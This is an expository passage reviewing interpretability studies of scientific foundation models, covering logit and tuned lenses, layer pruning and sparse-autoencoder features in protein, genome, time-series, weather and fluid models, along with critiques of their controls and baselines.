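Several studies of language models have found that skipping many of the later layers changes the output only slightly. Siji and colleagues tested whether the same is true of 26 protein models from seven families. Four of the families are ESM-2, ESM3, ProGen2 and ProGen3. The others are Profluent-E1, a fill-in-the-blank model that can use related proteins as context, and DPLM and DPLM2, diffusion models that learn to restore a corrupted sequence over many steps. DPLM2 also handles structure.

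In their first experiment, which used 40 proteins and no lens, they skipped one layer at a time, only at some positions, by leaving out what it adds to the residual stream. In the fill-in-the-blank and diffusion models, they hid 15 percent of a protein's amino acids, skipped the layer at a random subset of positions, and measured how much later states changed at the hidden positions where they had not skipped it. Any such change must have travelled between positions, so the experiment measures how much the later layers depend on what the skipped layer computed elsewhere in the protein.

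Skipping an early layer usually changed the later states a lot, while skipping a late one changed them little. In ESM-2, this contrast was visible at 35 million parameters and clear from 150 million. At 15 billion, a large share of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. Some of this is expected, because a change near the end has fewer layers in which to grow. The fill-in-the-blank and diffusion models also had a group of early layers with weak effects. In ProGen3, which runs only part of the network for each token, the contrast between early and late layers did not become clearer with size.

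In their second experiment, Siji and colleagues trained tuned lenses on about 435,000 protein sequences and compared each layer's prediction with the final one. The KL divergence between the two fell towards the later layers in all seven families. In many models, the top-ranked amino acid matched the final choice fairly often in early layers, and the match rate stayed roughly level through much of the network. They conclude that the top choice is often settled well before the last layer, and that the later layers mainly adjust the probabilities. The larger ESM-2 models fit this description less well because their match rate rises most in the final layers.

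High early agreement is also less impressive in a protein model than in a language model. A random guess among about twenty amino acids matches the final choice about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.002 percent for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Always guessing the same common amino acid can do better. If a model's final choice were leucine at 15 percent of the hidden positions, a lens that always predicted leucine would score 15 percent.

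A tuned lens can learn to give a constant answer through its offset bₖ alone. Before the first layer of ESM-2, it must give the same answer at every masked position, because these positions all start from the same mask vector and the model adds positional information only through attention. Any agreement at that depth comes from amino-acid frequencies that the lens learned in training. Agreement at later layers is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

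The third experiment measured how well each layer's predictions match laboratory results. To score a mutation with a fill-in-the-blank model, Siji and colleagues hid the position and computed

log p(mutant amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

from the layer's decoded probabilities. They then compared the ranking of the mutations with the measured ranking in each ProteinGym experiment. In ESM-2 models of every size, the first half of the layers improved the scores little. From 650 million parameters upward, the scores were strong by the middle layers and rose only slightly towards the end. Profluent-E1 made most of its gains before the last 40 percent of its layers, and the largest ProGen2 models changed little after the first half.

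For these scores, Siji and colleagues used the original output head at every layer, with no translator. A poor score in an early layer could therefore mean that the information is not there yet, or that it is in coordinates the head cannot decode, as in the yes-or-no example. The late-layer plateau is safer evidence because the head can evidently decode those states.

### Why ESM3 improves late

ESM3's ProteinGym scores, by contrast, are nearly flat over roughly the first 60 percent of the layers, and most of the gains come after that. Drift alone could produce such a curve, but the late gains are probably real, because the layer-skipping experiment needs no output head and gave a consistent result. Skipping ESM3's earliest layers had the weakest effect on its outputs, and the layers with the largest effect were clustered around the middle.

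Siji and colleagues gave ESM3 the same proteins twice, once as sequence only and once as structure only, and compared the two sets of activations. In the first 60 percent of the layers, the sequence and structure activations had high cosine similarity, even between layers at different depths. After that point the similarity dropped sharply and remained mostly between layers at about the same depth. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert sequence and structure into a common form, and that the later layers do most of the prediction.

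DPLM2 also handles both kinds of input but shows no such break. Its training started from a DPLM already trained on sequences, and it uses a single vocabulary and output head for both kinds of input, whereas ESM3 has separate ones.

The timing fits, but cosine similarity is weak evidence for alignment. As with the time-series mixtures, a large common component could produce the similarity, even if it were only a constant offset in ESM3's early layers. Subtracting the average activation before the comparison would rule this out. The sequence-only ESM C offers another test. If aligning sequence with structure delays the gains, they should come earlier in ESM C.

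The same study used the plain logit lens to decode ESM3's predictions from structure alone and from sequence and structure together. With both inputs, the KL divergence stayed fairly high through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply near the end. A tuned lens would show whether the prediction itself forms that late or only becomes readable then.

### Similar layers in time-series models

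There seems to be no published logit-lens or tuned-lens study of a time-series or genomic model. Chronos would be a convenient subject because it predicts from a fixed vocabulary, so every layer would yield a provisional forecast. Researchers have used other methods to study how time-series models use their depth.

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, compared layers with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y hold the activations of two layers for the same inputs, one input per row and with the averages subtracted, then

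CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating or shifting all the activations of a layer leaves CKA unchanged. In the yes-or-no example, the middle and final layers have a CKA of exactly 1, even though the logit lens misreads the middle one. CKA can therefore detect similar content under drift, but it does not say what the content is.

The large versions of MOMENT, Chronos and Moirai all contained runs of consecutive layers with similar activations. In MOMENT-Large, which has 24 layers, the runs were layers 1–5, 9–18 and 19–23. Wiliński and colleagues kept the first and last layer of each run and removed the layers between them, 14 in all.

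Without retraining, the pruned model filled in missing values much less accurately. Its mean absolute error rose from 0.372 to 0.727 on electricity data and from 0.492 to 0.878 on traffic data. Removing only the inner layers of the third run raised the error far less, and not at all on five of nine datasets. After fine-tuning, the model with all 14 layers removed forecast about as well as the full one, with a squared error of 0.388 against 0.385 on one standard dataset. Pruning every run in Chronos-Large roughly doubled its error on one electricity dataset but slightly improved its forecasts of one set of yearly series.

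Luc, Lemonnier and Redko (2026), in *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining*, found a similar limit in Chronos-2, a newer model with 12 blocks. They ranked the blocks by the cosine similarity between input and output, reasoning that a block that barely changes its input is a good candidate for removal. The last block had a similarity of 0.576, and all the others were between 0.85 and 0.96. Removing the most redundant block lowered forecasting skill over 25 tasks by about one point on one measure and raised it slightly on another. Removing six blocks made the errors on six calibration tasks about 70 percent larger than those of a naive forecast that repeats the last season, even though each of the six changed its input only a little.

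Larger cuts are possible if the pruned model is trained further. In *The Few Govern the Many*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2025) kept, on average, fewer than 30 percent of the layers in eight time-series models. After fine-tuning, the pruned models matched or improved accuracy on more than 95 percent of tasks. This is good evidence that a much shallower network can perform these tasks, but weaker evidence that the removed layers did nothing in the original model, because the remaining layers may have learned to compensate during fine-tuning.

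### Decoding the weather

A weather model's decoder serves as its output head, so a lens produces a complete set of weather maps. Beylich and colleagues applied both lenses to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. Decoding intermediate states directly failed in all three models. The maps showed imprints of the model's mesh or attention windows, and some variables had impossibly large values, especially in early layers. Adding translators substantially lowered the loss at every intermediate depth.

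Each translator applies the same matrix and offset at every location on the globe, so it cannot move information between locations. For each model, Beylich and colleagues trained the translators on about 1,170 forecasts from 2020, minimising the squared difference between the translated state and the model's final state.

This is straightforward in GraphCast, where the state keeps its size throughout. The changes of resolution and the skip connections in the two U-Nets make it harder. To decode one of the low-resolution states of ArchesWeather, Beylich and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

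1. They translated the state into the form it normally has after block 28, just before the model enlarges the grid.
2. They ran the model's own enlarging step.
3. They attached the state from after block 4, which the skip connection carries forward.
4. They translated the combined vector into the form of the final state and passed it to the decoder.

Aurora lowers its resolution twice and then raises it twice, so its lowest-resolution states need three translators. Using a single translator to map a state straight to the final layer gave worse results because it lost the fine detail in the skip connections.

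The repair makes the decoded maps harder to interpret. Every map decoded from the middle of ArchesWeather also contains the state after block 4, so a sharp front on the map may come from that earlier state. The difference between two consecutive decodings better shows what a block contributes, since both contain the same early state.

To measure drift, Beylich and colleagues computed the covariance matrix C of the activations at each depth, which records how strongly each pair of channels varies together. They compared depths i and j by

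Sᵢⱼ = ⟨Cᵢ, Cⱼ⟩ / (‖Cᵢ‖ ‖Cⱼ‖),

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Before translation, similarity declined steadily with distance in GraphCast and within each stage of the U-Nets. After translation, the matrices were much more alike across depth, though less so in ArchesWeather. Beylich and colleagues infer that most of the drift is a change of coordinates and not of content.

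This comparison probably makes the translators look better than they are, because their training pushes every state towards the same target. A few strong directions can also dominate a covariance matrix. Belrose and colleagues saw this in Pythia 12B, where the gradual drift became visible only after they removed two outlier dimensions. Still, the failure of direct decoding shows that the layers of these weather models do not share one coordinate system that the decoder can read.

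Beylich and colleagues used the translators to decode 48 forecasts from 2020 at every depth. The loss fell with almost every block, whereas the protein models had long plateaus. The first blocks of each stage reduced the loss most. Predictions of sea-level pressure and 500 hPa geopotential, which is roughly the height at which pressure falls to half its surface value, were already good in the early blocks. Humidity predictions improved most in the later blocks.

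The early blocks made broad corrections and the later ones added detail. In GraphCast's forecast for 10 March 2020, the first blocks changed geopotential over Europe and the North Atlantic by up to about 300 m²/s², and the late blocks by about 40. To put a number on the scale of each change, Beylich and colleagues computed its average wavenumber,

Σ ℓP(ℓ) / Σ P(ℓ),

where P(ℓ) is the strength of the pattern at wavenumber ℓ and a higher ℓ means finer detail. Between the first change and the last, the average for geopotential rose from 13 to 71 in GraphCast, from 27 to 107 in Aurora and from 12 to 25 in ArchesWeather.

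The decoded winds also followed geostrophic balance to a degree that depended on scale. For patterns larger than about 1,000 km, the ratio of unbalanced to balanced wind was at most about 0.2 from the earliest layers on, except in ArchesWeather, where it began at 0.3. For smaller patterns, the imbalance shrank by about 30 percent during processing.

All three models share most of these behaviours, which raises the separate question of whether they have learned the same representations.

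### A forecast before the first block

The most surprising result is that decoding the state before any processor block had run gave a rough forecast. If the encoder only compressed the weather and the decoder only unpacked it, decoding this state would have returned the input. Beylich and colleagues subtracted the latest input from each forecast to isolate the predicted change, then correlated the change decoded before the first block with the full model's.

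| Model | Correlation, 500 hPa geopotential | Correlation, temperature at 2 m | Squared error for most variables, relative to assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 0.82 | 0.94 | 30–70% |
| Aurora | 0.61 | 0.45 | 50–85% |
| ArchesWeather | 0.61 | 0.46 | 60–80% |

The early maps show the large mid-latitude waves already displaced downstream. GraphCast's advantage on temperature may come from having incoming solar radiation as an input, which helps with the daily cycle.

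Before the first block, distant points on the grid have exchanged no information, so it is not obvious how the models can forecast a moving wave. Part of the answer is that each model receives two successive states of the atmosphere. Take a single wave that travels at constant speed, z(t) = sin(kx − ωt). A trigonometric identity gives

z(t + 1) = 2 cos(ω) z(t) − z(t − 1).

The next value at any point is a weighted sum of the last two values there. The real atmosphere contains many waves with different speeds, so fixed weights cannot be right for all of them. But a few large waves account for much of the variation in geopotential. The encoder and decoder also take in each point's immediate surroundings, its position and the time of day.

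A difference between the models' decoded maps fits this account well. The maps of GraphCast and Aurora show the atmospheric tide, a pressure oscillation with a period of 12 hours. Both models forecast 6 hours ahead, which is half a cycle. ArchesWeather forecasts 24 hours ahead, which is two full cycles, so the tide cancels out of the predicted change. Beylich and colleagues report no tide in its maps.

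### The translator's share of the work

Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder contribute substantially to the forecast. However, they placed a translator between the two, an affine map trained to predict the model's final state. Such a map can compute the weighted sum in the wave example, and the loss was much higher when the researchers decoded the same state without a translator. The rough forecast therefore comes from the encoder, translator and decoder together, and the experiment does not separate their contributions.

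Training the translator to match the model's own output keeps it from learning facts about the world that the model lacks, but also trains it to imitate the layers that the lens skips. Where those layers compute something close to linear, the translator can compute it instead, and the lens will show a prediction at a layer where the model has not yet computed it.

The progression from large to small scales may partly have the same cause. A regression that minimises squared error predicts the average of the outcomes consistent with its input, and averaging blurs small features before large ones. The translator can predict less of the final output from early states, so their decoded maps would look smoother even if the blocks did not work in order of scale. Averaging would also preserve geostrophic balance, because it is a linear relation between wind and pressure.

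Some evidence suggests that the progression is more than blur. In Aurora, the progression jumps back to larger scales at the start of the stage with the coarsest grid, as expected if the blocks themselves were responsible. Beylich and colleagues also cite earlier work on the models' internal increments that found a similar order.

Controls could settle much of this. In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) used suitable controls for linear probes on Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems. They compared the trained model with a copy with random weights, a copy with its trained blocks in the wrong order, and separate models trained on the raw input. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probe on Toto scored 0.766 at telling shorter from longer sampling intervals, against 0.547 for random weights, 0.567 for shuffled blocks and 0.633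 for the best raw-input model. But Toto scored only 0.471 at telling roughly how many variables a series contains, while the best raw-input model scored 0.961.

For a weather model, the equivalent comparisons would be to fit a linear regression directly from the two input states to the forecast, and to train translators on an encoder with random weights. If either came close to a correlation of 0.82 for GraphCast's geopotential, little of that correlation could be attributed to the trained encoder. Beylich and colleagues do not report these comparisons.

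Even if the translator contributed nothing to a decoded prediction, the decoding would show only that the prediction is available at that layer. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite it, and *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) classifies logit-lens results as evidence about representation, not causation.

Belrose and colleagues ran a causal test of the tuned lens on Pythia 410M, a language model. They found the directions in one layer's activations that most affected the lens's output, erased each one by setting it to its average value, and ran the rest of the model. Directions with larger effects on the lens's output also tended to have larger effects on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none had a large effect on the lens alone. The protein and weather studies do not include this test. In GraphCast, it would mean erasing a direction that the translator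 depends on and checking whether the final forecast changes in the same way as the decoded one.

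## Sparse features and how they are matched to known science

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activations and get a dictionary of thousands of directions. An SAE needs no labels, unlike a probe, and does not depend on the model's output head, unlike a lens. After training, researchers try to work out what each direction stands for. In a scientific model, they can compare the direction with records of known binding sites, genes or storms.

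### From activation to features and back

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x, a vector of d numbers, into n feature values, where n is usually several times larger than d:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc).

The function σ is the sparsity rule, which sets most of the values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the values that remain:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

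Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a constant offset plus a weighted sum of a few directions. In the standard version, which Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, set out for protein models, σ replaces negative values with zero, and training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values, multiplied by a penalty λ.

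A dictionary can separate more concepts than there are dimensions. For example, three features in a two-dimensional space could have directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with an encoder that uses the same directions and no offsets. If only the first concept is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, the sparsity rule leaves 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly. If the first two concepts are present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the decoder returns a vector only half as long as the original. The method works well when few concepts are active at once, which is also when superposition is useful to a network.

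As a side effect, the penalty always makes a feature's value too low. If one feature of unit length has a true strength of a, training chooses its value z to minimise (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2. Many newer dictionaries avoid this with TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the kB largest values across a batch of B activations, so complicated inputs can use more features than simple ones.

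A dictionary that reconstructs its input well may not have learned the right features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK dictionary recovered 98.4 percent of them with k = 20 but only 23.4 percent with k = 50, and nobody knows the right k for a protein or weather model.

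### Giving a feature a label

Suppose that a feature of a protein model is active on 80 residues (the amino acids of a chain) in a test set. Curators have marked 100 residues in that set as belonging to binding sites, and 60 residues are in both groups. The feature's precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.60. The usual summary is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67.

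Feature values are continuous, so researchers need a threshold above which a feature counts as active. They typically try several thresholds and choose the best combination of feature and threshold on one set of proteins, then compute the final score on another. The second set is essential because a dictionary of 10,000 features and a list of 400 concepts make four million pairs, some of which will match by luck.

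Recall counted per residue is low for a feature that is active on only a few positions in a domain. In ESM-2, Simon and Zou found a feature that is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. All its activations in the test set were inside the right domain, but the domain is hundreds of residues long, so recall was only 0.011. They therefore count recall per domain, treating a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it, which raised recall to 1.0. In the binding-site example, if the 100 residues formed five sites and the feature touched all five, F1 would rise from 0.67 to 0.86. A high per-domain score shows that a feature picks out the right domains, but not that it marks where they begin and end.

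F1 also depends on how common the concept is. A feature that is active everywhere has an F1 of 0.09 for a concept that covers 4.8 percent of positions, and 0.95 for one that covers 90 percent.

Researchers who study language models often describe features without using a database. They show another language model the passages on which a feature is most active, ask for a description, and test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. The blog post *contrastive feature search* points out that this does not carry over directly, because neither a language model nor an experienced biologist can tell what a string of nucleotides is for by looking at it. Simon and Zou worked around this by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the database entries for 40 proteins, along with the feature's peak activation on each. They then tested how well 1,200 of the resulting descriptions predicted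 peak activations on other proteins.

The search can also start from the concept, as it did for Evo 2. Researchers average each feature's value over positions where the concept is present, subtract its average over positions where the concept is absent, and look at the features with the largest differences. The subtraction removes features that are equally active with or without the concept. If all the DNA comes from the bacterium *E. coli*, the strongest features in its coding regions may respond to bacterial DNA rather than to coding regions, but they will be about as strong outside those regions and will cancel out.

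### Proteins

Simon and Zou trained one dictionary for each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2, expanding 320 neurons into more than 10,000 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a hand-annotated protein database. In the best layer, 2,548 features had an F1 above 0.5 with some concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered 143 concepts, while the neurons covered 15.

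Part of this gap arises because the dictionary has about 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, and so more chances to match. About a quarter of the features matched a concept, compared with 14 percent of the neurons. But size alone cannot explain the result, because a dictionary trained on ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched no Swiss-Prot concepts.

There are 2,548 features for 143 concepts, so many features share a label. Three features in one group were active in the binding sites of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. One responded to the helix and strand just before the catalytic loop, and the other two responded to different regions near the loop. In another group, three features were labeled as the same barrel-shaped receptor found in bacterial membranes. One was specific to that receptor, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two scored 0.793 and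 0.611 because they also responded to other barrels.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the same tendency in language models, where a dictionary spreads one concept over several features, and call it splitting. They also describe absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over some of a general feature's examples, so the general feature does not activate on them. An inactive feature therefore does not prove that the concept is absent. The barrel features show splitting without absorption, since the two general features stayed active on the special case.

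Other features mix several unrelated concepts. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by building annotations into the training. They reserved some features for named concepts, used a classifier trained on the annotations to set those features' directions, and left the other features free. The reconstruction tended to rely on the free features instead of the named ones. To correct this, they raised each named feature to at least the average level of the free ones whenever the classifier detected its concept. The need for this correction suggests that biologists' categories are not the most efficient units for reconstructing a protein model's activations. The method makes features easier to label, but it cannot test whether a dictionary finds human concepts unaided.

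The largest labelled dictionary of features from a protein model is the one for ESM C. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how it expands layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter model into 16,384 features, with 64 active at each residue. GPT-5 agents described every feature and sorted them into 14 categories. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096 features) and ligand-binding sites (2,984). Another 967 features respond to unusual amino-acid composition, which an untrained network could also pass on from its input.

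Hu and colleagues tested the features on 4,868 microbial enzymes from 161 classes. A logistic regression on each protein's 64 strongest features predicted the right class 78.9 percent of the time. The same method scored 57.3 percent when it used runs of three amino acids instead of the features, and BLASTp, the standard tool for finding related proteins, scored 80.5 percent. BLASTp found no relative for 123 of the 974 test proteins. For 62.1 percent of those 123, the correct class was among the regression's top five predictions. When the researchers held out a whole class, they could still identify its broad family from the features 47.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.6 percent from runs of three amino acids and 14.3 percent by chance.

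So the features contain information about enzymes that goes beyond close family resemblance. But the test doesn't show that the dictionary added anything, because it lacks a probe on ESM C's original activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues call for this comparison in language models, where stronger baselines on the original activations have reduced the apparent advantage of SAE features.

The test is even weaker evidence about the GPT-5 descriptions, because the regression never used them. Hu and colleagues report that the most informative features have sensible descriptions. For hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules with water, the description of the most informative feature mentions the catalytic triad that many of them share. But that feature's mutual information with enzyme class is 0.025, while a feature that marked the 1,100 hydrolases in the dataset perfectly would score at least 0.53.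 Most of the accuracy must come from combining many weak features, which makes it harder to explain a prediction with the description of a single feature.

### When the state belongs to pairs of residues

An SAE assumes one activation vector per position. Models that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins often lack this layout. Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together, keeps a vector sᵢ for each token and a second vector zᵢⱼ for each pair of tokens. The pair vectors control how attention moves information between tokens. A complex of 500 tokens has 250,000 pair vectors, so an ordinary SAE would produce a separate list of features for each pair. It would also miss concepts spread across the token and pair vectors.

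Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, describe a dictionary that assigns features only to tokens but reconstructs both states. It works in three steps:

1. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, summarises how each token behaves as a row and as a column of the pair table. The result is a short vector mᵢ.
2. The encoder takes sᵢ and mᵢ together and computes one sparse list of features, hᵢ.
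3. One decoder rebuilds sᵢ from hᵢ. Another rebuilds each pair vector from the features of its two tokens, as ẑᵢⱼ = D_row hᵢ + D_col hⱼ + b.

The sum in the last step limits what the dictionary can express. For any four tokens, it implies

ẑ₁₃ + ẑ₂₄ = ẑ₁₄ + ẑ₂₃.

Suppose one coordinate of the pair vector is 1 when two residues touch and 0 otherwise, and the only contacts are between residues 1 and 3 and between residues 2 and 4. The left side should then be 2 and the right side 0, so the decoder cannot reproduce this pattern. PairSAE can represent a residue's general role in its interactions, such as being part of a binding pocket, but not exactly which residue it touches. This limitation matters because contacts are the best-established finding from probes on protein models.

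The labels still look good by the measure Migliorini and colleagues used, the share of database concepts for which some Boltz-2 feature reached an F1 of 0.5. When they scored each token, the share was 29.1 percent at layer 33 and 24.0 percent at layer 64. When they counted recall per complex, it was 53.2 and 49.6 percent. Their baseline, single neurons from the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, reached 0.8 percent per token and 19.7 percent with recall per complex. Because the baseline comes from a different model, the gap combines the effect of the dictionary with any advantage Boltz-2 has over ESM-2. A baseline of Boltz-2 neurons would separate the two.

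A regression on 291 of the 16,384 features also explained about half the variance in Boltz-2's own predictions of binding strength (R² = 0.528). Most of the ten most influential features were active on the small molecule, not the protein. These features have no labels because databases contain few annotations for small molecules.

### Genomes

In the preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a dictionary of 32,768 features for layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter model's 32 layers. An average of 64 features are active at each nucleotide. They trained the dictionary on a billion activations from microbes and from 16 species of more complex organisms. Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked on the project, explains in *Interpreting Evo 2* that this layer had the most interesting biological features on first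 inspection. That is a reasonable way to choose a layer, but it means the published features come from the layer that looked most promising.

To find features for gene structure, Brixi and colleagues took 50 stretches of human chromosome 1 that are rich in exons, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps in the final transcript. They scored each feature by

Σᵢ fᵢ(4mᵢ − 3),

where fᵢ is its activation at base i, and mᵢ is 1 inside the element they were looking for and 0 outside. Activation outside the element therefore counts against a feature three times as heavily as activation inside counts for it. From the best candidates they picked one feature each for coding sequence, introns (the parts that the cell cuts out), exon starts and exon ends. They then measured F1 on 1,000 human genes with at least five exons.

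This is a much better check than a few attractive examples, but two details make high scores easier to achieve. The target for exon starts was the first 25 bases of each exon, a length the researchers chose after seeing where the feature was active. Introns also make up most of a typical human gene. In a gene that is 90 percent intron, a feature active at every base would have an F1 of 0.95 for introns, so only a score's margin above such a baseline is informative.

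Brixi and colleagues also applied the four features to the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data, and the features followed the exons and introns there too. But they tested only one gene, and they took its exon positions from the African elephant, a close relative whose genome was in the training data.

The best-tested feature, number 19746, responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's chromosome. Brixi and colleagues selected it by comparing prophages with other DNA in 100 microbial genomes. In *E. coli*, it was active on known prophages and on CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between copies of a repeated sequence.

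To test whether the model had simply memorised viral sequences, Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers, and the feature stayed active. They then restored the spacers and replaced every repeat with the same scrambled sequence, and the activation vanished only on the first two spacers. When each repeat got a different scrambled sequence, the normal pattern disappeared. This is what one would expect if a left-to-right model can recognise the array only after a repeat recurs. The results are evidence against memorisation, but they also show that the feature responds to the layout of a CRISPR array even when there is no viral DNA in it, so "prophage" is only an approximate name.

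In a later outside test, *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) applied this feature to 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it marked the prophages cleanly, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After smoothing and filtering, its average Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for geNomad, a conventional tool. A score of 0.636 is strong for a single feature, but the variation between genomes shows that one well-chosen example could be misleading.

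The concept also seems to depend on training. Lindsey and colleagues trained probes to distinguish viral from bacterial fragments. Pretraining raised the probe score from 0.583 to 0.951 for Nucleotide Transformer v2 and from 0.260 to 0.910 for megaDNA. They argue that earlier benchmarks, on which untrained models did as well as trained ones, were too easy.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a broader study of Evo 2, compares features with the model's raw activations on 55 tests of human genome annotation. Features matched the annotations better than raw activations did in 42 tests, and 26 tests had an F1 above 0.7. Training the dictionary on several species and on longer stretches of DNA improved how well it recovered human concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of scoring on HyenaDNA,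 a much smaller model, to match features to the sites where regulatory proteins bind.

### Weather and fluids

Meteorology has fewer ready-made categories than biology. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, note that experts on fluid motion disagree about what counts as a coherent structure. They trained dictionaries on 2.39 billion activation vectors from layer 8 of GraphCast's 16-block processor, collected by running one forecast step for every six hours of 40 years of weather. The dictionary they discuss most has 4,096 features, 32 of them active at each mesh point.

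The average activity of the features over time showed clear cycles of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. The half-day and half-year cycles arise because a feature that responds to daylight or winter is active at one time in one half of the world and at the opposite time in the other. One feature was active in dry regions in the early morning, and another followed the band of heavy rain near the equator. Two others rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice.

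GraphCast has sea-ice features even though it neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it, but note that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice varies with the seasons, and so does incoming solar radiation, which is one of GraphCast's inputs. Any strongly seasonal polar feature would therefore track the ice fairly well. A stricter test would remove the average seasonal cycle and check whether the feature still distinguishes low-ice years from high-ice years.

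For tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette had labels from global maps on which volunteers had outlined storms. The best single feature reached an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron. That is just short of Simon and Zou's cut-off of 0.5, but random guessing would score close to zero because mesh points without a cyclone outnumber those with one by about 10,000 to one. The feature was active in all the major ocean basins and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida. MacMillan and Ouellette also altered the feature to see how the forecast storms changed.

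Some features had little to do with the weather and were active in a fixed pattern that followed GraphCast's mesh, where only some points have long-range connections. MacMillan and Ouellette call these features spurious, but they may accurately describe the model, because GraphCast has to handle well-connected points differently and its activations reflect that. Beylich and colleagues saw imprints of the same mesh when they decoded GraphCast's early layers directly.

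MacMillan and Ouellette trained a second dictionary on a GraphCast with random weights, and its features had daily and seasonal peaks too. The input fields already vary with the time of day and year, so any network that passes them along will contain such features. The peaks alone therefore don't show that the model learned these rhythms in training. On a map, the strongest features from the trained model resembled weather patterns, while those from the random one mostly covered fixed regions of the globe. They compared the maps by eye, and the random dictionary's best cyclone score would allow a quantitative comparison.

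Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, had more trouble with Walrus, a model from the research group Polymathic that simulates many kinds of continuous motion, including fluids. A dictionary for one layer gave them more than 20,000 features and no database to sort them with. They ranked the features with the help of enstrophy, which measures how much a flow is spinning:

enstrophy = ½ ∫ ω² dA,

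where ω is the local rotation and the integral runs over the area of the flow. They then studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other, under several settings of the simulation.

Groups of features sometimes played similar roles in different settings, but they did not correspond cleanly to the components into which physicists usually divide such flows. Possible reasons include that the dictionary is poor, that one layer is not enough, or that Walrus represents flow in its own terms. Ranking by enstrophy also favours features related to rotation. Walrus also sometimes produces structures that are too spread out or too concentrated, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald linked some of these errors to changes in which features were active. Since Walrus gets some of the physics wrong, it may not contain the variables physicists use.

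### What the databases leave out

Many features stay unlabelled because databases list only known concepts. Swiss-Prot provided labels for less than 20 percent of features across all layers of ESM-2 combined. For the single-cell model Geneformer, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports labels for 52.4 percent of features, but it used five databases and counted statistical enrichment as a match, which is a looser criterion. Having a language model write the labels helps only partly, because Claude, the model used, worked from Swiss-Prot entries and its descriptions have many of the same gaps.

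Missing annotations also distort the scores of features that do match. In the earlier example, the feature was active on 80 residues, 60 of them in known binding sites. If 15 of the other 20 are real binding sites that nobody has recorded, its precision rises from 0.75 to 0.94 and its F1 from 0.67 to 0.77. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of such gaps. Genomic models flagged 305 regions outside the known prophages, and 22 of them were judged likely to be real prophages after manual review. Most of the rest were weak viral signals or other mobile elements, so an unexplained activation more often marks something similar to the annotated concept than a real instance missing from the annotations.

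Selective reporting is another problem. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 3,575 papers that interpret machine-learning models in genomics. Most reported one to three successful examples and no failures. Nearly half judged success by looking at pictures, and 2.81 percent ran a laboratory experiment. Zhou and colleagues also tested five attribution methods, which, unlike SAEs, score how much each letter of the DNA matters to a prediction. All five found the binding sites of the regulatory protein CTCF reasonably well but almost entirely missed those of two others, SP1 and TBP. A paper that showed only CTCF would have made any of these methods look reliable.

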